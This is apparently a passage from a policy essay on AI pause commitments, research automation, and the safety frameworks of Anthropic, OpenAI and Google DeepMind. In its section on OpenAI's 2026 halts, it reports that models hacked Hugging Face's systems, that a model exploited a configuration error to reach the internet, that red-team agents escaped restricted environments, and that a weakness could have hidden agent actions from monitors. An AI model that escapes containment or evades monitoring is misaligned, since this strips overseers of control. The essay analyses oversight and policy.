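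A brief lead could also become decisive. In Davidson's more extreme scenario, software improves ten times as fast as in 2023, so a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the 2023 pace. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in power. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) think an acceleration driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country. An acceleration that also required faster chip design and production would spread power across more countries and industries.

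But this possibility also makes an early pause more damaging to the leader. If the developer that is ahead in a particular month wins everything, a leader loses whether it gave up its lead two years or one week before that month. An early pause is less damaging than a late one only if the leader has time to recover, for example by spending more on chips. It could then get by with a year of extra spending, when a late pause would have lost it everything.

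Investors and governments could punish a late pause more than an early one. Outside investors pay for most of what AI laboratories spend, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so a laboratory's budget depends on what they expect of it. Investors who were counting on automated research might refuse to fund a company that stopped just as such research became possible. The company would then also lose the chips that would have helped it recover. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of Washington's interest in AI to a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. A government that held this belief could pressure a leading developer heavily not to stop.

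Political opposition that slows all developers can also reduce what any one of them loses by pausing, because its rivals can't get the power and buildings they need. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Amodei argues that developers would lose no commercial advantage at all through coordinated pacing.

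The first premise should therefore be narrower. Automation makes a late pause more costly than an early one to the extent that a developer can recover from the early one, didn't know what was coming, or faces penalties that apply only later. Growth in chips and staff is good reason to think developers can partly recover from an early pause, and forecasters' disagreement shows real uncertainty about what is coming. The case for special penalties is more speculative. Automation seems likely to raise the cost of a pause moderately, but the size of the speedup doesn't directly measure that increase.

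### Copying and catching up

The worked example assumes that the two developers learn nothing from each other. In practice, methods spread through publications, staff who change jobs, and products that rivals can study. This can either reduce or increase what a developer gives up by pausing.

A pause loses the leader less ground if the rival's progress depends on the leader's. Suppose that half of the rival's pace comes from copying the leader's latest models, and that the copying stops when the leader has nothing new to copy. The rival then gains only two months during a four-month pause, so a leader that was four months ahead keeps half its lead. The Substack essay *America First* applies this reasoning to open models, which anyone can download, and suggests that slowing American laboratories would probably slow open models from the rest of the world too. The essay relies on AI researcher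 Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what accounts for open models' performance, and its author doesn't know how confident Leech is in the numbers.

Anthropic also believes that Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American models. It accuses them of large-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, and says this is one of the main ways they have kept up. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it wants stronger action against distillation. If the claim is right, a pause by the leading American developers would slow their Chinese rivals as well. But most of that slowing would come from stopping releases, because the rivals can distill only the models they can access. American developers could keep improving their models internally, which would protect their lead but would not reduce the risks from what happens inside their laboratories.

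Copying can make a pause set the leader back further if it gives the rival the research speedup too. In the worked example, the rival had to reach the automation level with its own models. Suppose instead that it can rent the leader's model for research, so that both developers triple their pace in month 0. Without a pause, the leader stays four months of progress ahead. If the leader sells access and then pauses for four months, the rival makes 12 months of progress and ends up eight months ahead. The leader forgoes the same 12 months of its own progress as in the worked example, but it ends up far behind instead of only losing its lead.

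A developer that falls behind during a pause can also copy its rivals' discoveries instead of making them all itself, which limits how far the pause sets it back. Copying helps less if rivals keep their best models private. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories, which used to publish many of theirs, are starting to keep them private.

Davidson described another effect of secrecy in his talk. Developers can roughly track one another's computing power, because large chip purchases are hard to hide, so they have some idea of how fast a rival can move. Software progress is much harder to observe. If it became the main source of progress, a developer that had paused might suspect a rival of racing ahead and have no way to find out. It would then expect to lose more by pausing, even if the rival was doing nothing unusual. Theft would add to the problem. If a model capable of speeding up research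 were stolen from even one poorly secured laboratory, every other developer would have to consider that someone reckless might be using it.

### How sudden the acceleration could be

The timing of a trigger matters most if automation quickly increases what a developer gives up by pausing. If AI speeds up research a little each year, there is no obvious deadline for pausing, and a trigger that comes six months late does little harm. But if a single new model triples the pace of research, most of the increase could happen during a six-month delay.

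Davidson expected a gradual acceleration but took the possibility of a sudden one seriously. Once AI can do all the cognitive work of a laboratory's researchers, he argued, the chips that trained it could run a huge number of copies. In his illustrative calculation, they process 40 million forward passes (single runs of input through the model) a second. Even if it took a thousand passes to match one second of a human researcher's thought, this would be equivalent to about 40,000 people working without rest, compared with the few hundred who were improving the leading systems at each laboratory when he wrote.

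Davidson thought it possible, but far from certain, that this labour would make software progress ten times as fast. Training algorithms were then becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year, so ten years of progress in one year would make them about 10,000 times as efficient. He compared this to going from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) almost to GPT-4 (2023).

Several bottlenecks could prevent this, and the first that Davidson considered was diminishing returns. Suppose that one AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, which together double the number of copies that the laboratory can run. If the next doubling takes four papers, two researchers finish them in two months and progress accelerates. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. In general, progress slows down when each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before. Data from ImageNet,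 a standard test of image recognition, suggested that progress in that field was slightly accelerating by this measure, but Davidson called the data very noisy and doubted that they would carry over.

Training new models also takes months. A laboratory with a 10,000-fold gain in software could avoid much of this delay by training for one month instead of three, since this would reduce the compute used in training by only a factor of three.

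Davidson considered the need for large experiments the strongest objection. Researchers who think faster still have to wait for results, and many economists he had spoken to expected such bottlenecks to keep the acceleration far smaller than the increase in labour. In the extreme case, the bottlenecks would limit the acceleration to a factor of two or three, however many AI researchers a laboratory had. Davidson replied that abundant labour could make experiments more efficient, for instance by catching bugs in advance, stopping runs early, and replacing a few large experiments with many small ones. A reader of the published talk countered that academic and open-source researchers far outnumber those at the top laboratories but seem to make much less progress, presumably because they lack computing power. They also lack the laboratories' private knowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate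 the effect of computing power.

The worked example's factor of three is thus near the top of the range on the most sceptical view Davidson described, but far below what he thought possible. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. At that factor, the leader's four months would grow to eight months of progress instead of 12.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that research will be the first thing AI transforms. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs. They point out that most of a researcher's tasks require more than reasoning. A model must also act on its own, work with images and other kinds of data, and keep track of a long project. By the time AI can do all this well enough to replace a researcher, it should also be able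 to do most other jobs.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, pausing should become more expensive gradually, as businesses adopt AI, mainly because a developer would give up more revenue. Developments since then have only partly tested their view. AI has taken over much of the coding at Anthropic without taking over most jobs elsewhere, but they were writing about complete automation of the researcher's job, which has not happened. Partial automation could still speed up research enough to affect the cost of a pause.

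Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better models × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

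Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 per cent. The return to research compares growth in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in the effort that produces it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which makes the ratio 1. For the link from algorithms to capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. It rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. That leaves the gain in research effort per point on the index, r:

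1 × r × 6.5 > 1, so r > 0.15

Each additional point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the gain over that period was fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated for Mythos Preview, each point added about 9 per cent, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. This is well below 15 per cent, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the most recent points may have added more than the average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising.

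The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. Substituting that estimate alone roughly doubles the return to research and cuts the required gain from 15 to about 7 per cent per point, which is less than the estimated 9. But if AI had made researchers only twice as productive, at the upper end of METR's survey of technical workers, each point would have added just over 4 per cent, too little to meet either threshold.

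The same model gives another formula for the gain in research effort, which makes self-sustaining acceleration look further away. The gain is γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI models to do research and γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older data imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. For the gain to reach 0.15, a laboratory would therefore have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. No laboratory publishes this share. OpenAI has reported that the part of its research computing power devoted to internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months, but it has not reported the starting level.

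Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's cost, and AI can improve only one of them. The total cost can then fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training much more than others.

A temporary spurt in research changes what a leader would lose by pausing. Suppose a leader starts 4 months of progress ahead of its rival, and its pace triples for four months before returning to normal. The rival has the same spurt when it reaches the level where the leader's began. The gap widens to 12 months of progress by month 4, then shrinks back to 4 by month 8 as the rival speeds up. A pause that overlapped with the leader's spurt would deprive it of a large lead, but one it would have held only briefly.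 How much this matters depends on what a developer can do with such a lead in a few months.

The acceleration may also be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as writing software or solving mathematical problems. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration on all tasks. A leader that paused would then lose much progress on those tasks, but perhaps little of the revenue that depends on other abilities.

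In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This may not conflict with the account by Cunningham and colleagues, who used productivity figures mostly from before then. His claim also doesn't require the acceleration to be self-sustaining, since a laboratory can move much faster for a time while the feedback remains below that threshold.

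For a pause commitment, a large one-off speedup in research and a self-sustaining acceleration differ mainly in degree. A one-off tripling of research speed triples the progress lost to a pause of fixed length, while a self-sustaining acceleration increases that loss with every generation of models. Davidson's earlier modelling suggests that even a fast transition could take years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises its central prediction as about three years from AI that can do 20 per cent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with far more capable systems within another year. On that schedule, the progress lost by pausing would rise steeply, but over years, and a developer would have several chances to stop.

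### How far apart developers are

A developer's lead determines how long it can pause before a competitor passes it. Amodei, who heads one of the leading American developers, says they are often only a few months apart. By that rough estimate, the four-month lead in the worked example is realistic, if perhaps generous. A developer with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in a six-week pause.

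The gap between American and Chinese developers is probably larger, though estimates are vague. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead, but acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. *America First* describes open models from abroad as only months behind. Anthropic believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped distillation. That figure is a goal rather than a measurement of the current lead, and Anthropic has campaigned for both policies.

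The American lead over China is larger in computing power than in models. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the American advantage will be about 11 to 1 if the United States strengthens its restrictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a similar advantage of 10 to 1 and estimates that concrete demands for ordinary safety precautions, which do not include a pause, would reduce it by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent.

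An American developer that stops alone for a few months would therefore probably lose its place to another American company before a Chinese one caught up. If all the American developers stopped together, their order would stay the same, but their lead over China would shrink. A joint four-month pause would leave two months of a six-month lead, or more if Chinese laboratories had less to copy. The American developers would also still have their chips when they resumed. This advantage would matter more after automation, because a laboratory with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AI researchers of the same quality.

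## Whether developers keep pause commitments that become costly

Anthropic's promise to pause, made in September 2023 and withdrawn in February 2026, is the best test so far of the second premise, that developers abandon commitments that become too costly. The withdrawal seems to support the premise, but later in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped parts of their work even though no trigger set in advance had clearly required it.

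### How Anthropic's promise changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

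Anthropic's promise always included an exception. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

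The second version relaxed other parts of the policy too. Originally, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help required stricter safeguards. From October 2024, this ability led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first had in mind did not justify the stricter standard. The company also raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six.

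Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse regardless of its competitors. A more demanding standard requires a developer to make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe. That standard is now a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations.

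| Anthropic's situation | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| It has a significant lead but cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained | It does not train or deploy the model | It delays until it can show this or no longer has a significant lead |
| All its close competitors have strong safeguards and it does not | It does not train or deploy the model | It delays until it at least matches them |
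| A competitor is about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards | It makes no promise to delay |

If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Both of the remaining promises apply only to models that Anthropic considers "highly capable", which for now means models that could greatly speed up AI research. They therefore take effect after the speedup that an early trigger is meant to precede. The promise in the first row also limits how much of its lead Anthropic can lose. If Anthropic were four months ahead and considered a lead of less than two months insignificant (both numbers are invented), it could resume after losing two months of its lead. A developer can keep that kind of promise however fast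 research becomes, but the pause may end long before the safeguards are ready.

It may also be hard to tell when the promises apply. For them to apply, Anthropic needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model, or strong evidence that every competitor close to one has its risks under control. It admits that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its judgement.

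Anthropic needed no outside permission to make these changes. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic does not have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

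The main reason Anthropic gave for withdrawing the promise was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew the promise in advance.

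Williams and Freund report a second justification: the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. Once it did, it would have faced very expensive safeguards, or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the highest security standards, meant to protect a model's weights from the most capable states, were currently impossible to meet. A developer that promised to pause until it met such a standard could not foresee when the pause would end.

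Developers could fail to declare that a model has crossed a threshold as easily with an early trigger as with a late one. A developer that assesses its own models can avoid a pause without breaking or amending its commitment by concluding that the models fall just short of the threshold. An outside observer would then count the commitment as kept.

Unclear science is another possible explanation. Anthropic wrote that it could not say in detail which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough, and that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". This explains why it replaced specified controls with strong arguments for safety, but not why it dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic still promises to delay if it lacks such an argument and has a significant lead, and a standard clear enough to justify a delay in that case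 is also clear enough when a rival is close behind.

Without regulation, a developer that pauses can lose ground to competitors that don't. A law that held every developer to the same standard would remove most of that disadvantage. Karnofsky has said that his case for such commitments always depended on their leading to policy. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he suggested that early voluntary commitments include an exit in case a less careful developer came close to building better models. By 2026 he did not think sufficient regulation was likely.

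Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic did at the time. Anthropic has since done more. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on the company, Anthropic was promoting a draft bill in Congress by October that would let a judge halt a model. Only the Commerce Department could request a halt, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

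Competition therefore best explains the change, and the lack of a law made competition so hard to escape. But the old policy had an exit for this case, so Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper and used the exit when needed. Williams and Freund think that would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. They prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise that the company would not follow in practice. Their argument is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, and it also strongly supports the second premise, because they assume that the company would not have followed the promise.

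### A promise that people thought was binding

Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and failed to correct it, although a footnote gave the company a way out. One critic of the change recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. Others said that people had chosen jobs because of it. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what and who had relied on it.

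The dispute bears on how much a company loses by abandoning a promise. Anthropic lost some trust, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But the commercial damage seems to have been small. Less than nine months later, investors bought $81 billion of its shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may never have valued the promise, though, and employees and regulators may care about it more. Williams and Freund were less troubled than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause.

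The company did keep some expensive commitments. It developed the safeguards its policy required for models that might help with biological weapons, which Karnofsky describes as a great effort, and it did not lower them in version 3.0. The record suggests that a developer may spend heavily to keep a promise about safeguards, since it can continue to compete while doing so, but a promise to stop is harder to keep.

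### Before the measured acceleration

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026. By its own rating, AI was then doing less than 1 per cent of its research with only high-level human supervision. Later that year, on 5 November, METR reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought about 80 per cent of the speedup probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

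A developer can abandon a pause commitment before research automation makes it much harder to keep. In February, the threat from ordinary competition was enough. This weakens the case for an early trigger, because a developer that had to pause in 2024 or 2025 would also have faced competitors and might have found the same reasons to amend its policy.

Anthropic may instead have withdrawn the promise because it foresaw a much larger sacrifice. It presented its new recommendations as a plan for "a period of rapid advances in AI capabilities", and its old policy would have become most demanding at the thresholds still ahead. This reading is more favourable to early triggers, because if Anthropic had promised only one short pause at an early sign of automation, it could have completed that pause before foreseeing the larger sacrifice. Nothing Anthropic has published settles which reading is right,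 and both may be partly true.

### OpenAI's halts in August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says the company slowed down in response. It also cites preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework as a reason for slowing down.

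OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Immediately after the incident, it also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each job separately. When it published the statement, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of jobs involving Astra. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the more secure systems.

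OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the systems it monitored. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

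OpenAI later said that the August halt carried out its commitment to respond appropriately, by slowing or stopping if necessary, whenever it found that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. OpenAI did act as it said it would, but this commitment hardly restricts the company, because it judges the risk itself and can always find it acceptable. The possible "critical" rating comes closer to a real trigger. Even so, OpenAI described the slowdown as its own choice to take the time it needed, not as something its framework required.

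In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the gap to the older frameworks' focus on deploying finished models, and wrote that developers now needed to make training and evaluation safe as well. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI had begun to write a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. Altman also wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. That position is in tension with the clause in OpenAI's framework that allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system.

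The September halt went further. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models, so they could not help build their successors during the halt.

OpenAI ended that halt after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said the agents had found no trivial way to reach the internet while evading its monitors.

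The company gave this account on 23 October, three weeks after it resumed training. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had published findings from a trial review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

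The use of agents to test the defences suggests that automation can make a pause less burdensome, because a developer can resume sooner if AI speeds up the safety work that the pause is for. This helped with software flaws, which agents can search for and engineers can patch. It would help less if the developer had paused because nobody could measure a model's aims.

OpenAI also shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This is weaker evidence about a developer's willingness to stop, because a developer can withhold a release without slowing its research.

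### Anthropic's delays

In February, the month it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic began holding back its model Mythos. The delay lasted until June, much longer than either of OpenAI's. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Staff could use a preview version in the meantime, so the delay hurt Anthropic's commercial position more than its research.

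The six-week delay to pretraining affects development directly and is meant to improve security and alignment. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He called six weeks a substantial delay, partly because American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as a year ago, as METR estimates, a complete stop of six weeks would lose it about 11 weeks of progress at the old pace. The actual loss should be smaller, because the delay affects only pretraining. Anthropic can still improve its methods and existing models, and it released new versions of two of them, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November.

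Customers only see a new model months after pretraining begins. Tech Trenches is therefore right that whatever Anthropic sells this quarter arrived on schedule, but that isn't a good measure of the delay's cost. Customers also move to new models quickly. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that more than 80 per cent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If the delay postpones the next release by six weeks, Anthropic will have to rely on ageing models for six weeks longer in 2027.

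Investors did not seem worried. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Anthropic also joined a major share index that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares, so it is unclear how much of the rise was a response to the delay. Still, a fall would have been better evidence that financial markets punish a developer for pausing.

### Whether outsiders can check

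Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic could know whether the delay happened. Outsiders did not see the original date in November and will not see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about the company's 14-day waiting period. By these standards, Anthropic falls short of its own position in June. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company said then that a pause among laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed.

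The prospectus provides some independent evidence of the delay. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, and said in it that the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". This appears to be the same delay. A company that makes a false statement in a prospectus risks legal action, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The prospectus does not establish the dates of the delay, or how much pretraining the company would have done in November without it.

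The two documents present the delay differently. The prospectus lists it among the risks to investors, gives better protection against theft of the model's weights as the reason, and warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers his company's voluntary steps to show that it believes in the principles he wants in law, one of which is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He gives alignment as a second reason for the delay.

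The larger difference is in what the company expects to do next. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as describing a business that depends on "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that would lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept independent evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does. This is one reader's summary of a long legal document, and companies tend to emphasize risks to the business in a prospectus. The two documents also don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can believe it must automate research to survive and still want a law that makes everyone do so more slowly. But if Zvi's reading is right, Anthropic has told its investors that it would give up a great deal by stopping alone for long.

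Verification could improve fairly soon. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could presumably confirm when a training run started. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company before its November report, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's halts are also hard to verify, since information about their length and scope comes largely from OpenAI itself.

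Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Rivals also need pacing to be verifiable, because a company that cannot tell whether Anthropic has slowed down has little reason to slow down in return.

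### Chosen pauses and promised ones

The pauses of 2026 rule out the strongest form of the second premise, that no developer will stop once AI has begun to speed up its research. Both companies stopped some work during a period of rapid progress and said that doing so hurt them. Anthropic's pretraining delay is the strongest evidence, because no incident forced it and the company's models were by then improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, by METR's estimate.

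The circumstances were unusually favourable, though. OpenAI had two breaches that raised its estimate of the danger at once. Staff were also pressing for restraint. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition in July for a mechanism to slow development, and that several safety staff had resigned in recent months. A company that ignored them risked losing more staff. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and in Zvi's opinion it clearly had the best model on offer by late October. A developer that was short of money or falling behind might have acted differently.

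The companies also chose when to stop and when to resume, so they could stop when it would do them little harm and resume before the harm grew too great. A commitment made in advance is meant to remove that choice, and the pause might last far longer. A one-year pause would be 33 times as long as OpenAI's 11-day halt in September. The developer's losses could grow by more than that, because a developer a few months ahead keeps its lead through an 11-day stop but could lose it entirely in a year.

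Neither company has since made a promise that would test this. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but Tech Trenches found no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body in the statement. Each company judges for itself whether its condition holds, so outsiders would find it hard to show that it had broken its word.

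No developer has yet faced a proper test of a pause commitment. Such a test would need a published trigger, a model that clearly met it, and a developer that stayed paused while its rivals caught up. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready, but it withdrew the promise before the competitive situation it feared had arisen.

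## Research-automation thresholds in current safety frameworks

The third premise, that current triggers come only after research automation has made pausing harder, is about half right. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks all set thresholds for research automation, and a model could cross some of them before research had sped up much. Crossing those leads to tighter security or a report. OpenAI's highest threshold requires a halt, and Anthropic still promises to delay in some competitive situations, but both commitments would apply only once research had accelerated or was about to.

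### What the three frameworks contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April, has one threshold for automated research. It covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. The policy's examples include energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research, because it thinks current models are probably strongest there and because faster AI research could bring every other danger on sooner.

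Anthropic reaches this threshold if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also reaches the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause.

The policy also has a threshold for sabotage. It applies when a company relies heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy to do lasting harm, for example by manipulating how the company trains their successors. A company could cross this threshold while people still did most of its research. Anthropic plans to respond with regular Risk Reports that describe the systems' abilities and tendencies, its own monitoring and the overall risk.

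The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "high" and a "critical" threshold for each kind of risk. A model rates high for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model well against theft. A model rates critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either from an agent with superhuman research ability or from several months in which models improved by a generation five times as fast as in 2024.

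That second sign would come very late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make progress equal to 15 months at the 2024 pace before it had to stop. It would then have to halt development only until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met its standard for critical models, and OpenAI sets that standard itself.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one threshold for accelerating AI research and another for automating it. A model crosses the first when its use in AI development has already sped up progress substantially beyond historical rates, so the company can identify the crossing only afterwards. It crosses the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost. Google DeepMind recommends strong protection against theft for models that cross the first threshold and stronger protection for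 those that cross the second. In both cases, it also reviews a safety case before releasing the model or using it widely inside the company.

All three companies occasionally revise these documents, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules. The table lists the research thresholds alongside the biological and cyber ones.

| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What crossing requires | Timing |
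|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, sabotage | Heavy reliance on AI with sensitive access and some autonomy | An account of the risk in Risk Reports | Probably before substantial acceleration |
| Anthropic, automated research | A model that could replace all research staff, or a doubled pace of AI progress | Security projects, full internal logging, alignment assessments and externally reviewed reports; a delay only in some competitive situations | At the doubling, or earlier if Anthropic forecasts it |
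| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, protection against theft | Before measured acceleration |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, high | Help equal to a capable engineer for every researcher | Strong protection against theft | Possibly before |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, critical | Fully automated research, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time for several months | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Long after |
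| OpenAI, biological and cyber, high | Help for novices with known weapons; automation that removes limits on the scale of attacks | Protection against theft and misuse | Independent of research speed |
| OpenAI, biological and cyber, critical | Help for experts with new weapons; unaided attacks on well-defended systems | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Independent of research speed |
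| Google DeepMind, research acceleration | Progress already substantially faster than historical rates | Strong protection against theft; a safety case | After the fact |
| Google DeepMind, research automation | A model that can do the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost | Stronger protection against theft; a safety case | Probably after |
| Google DeepMind, biological and cyber | Enough help to attackers to add severe harm | Moderate protection against theft; a safety case before release | Independent of research speed |

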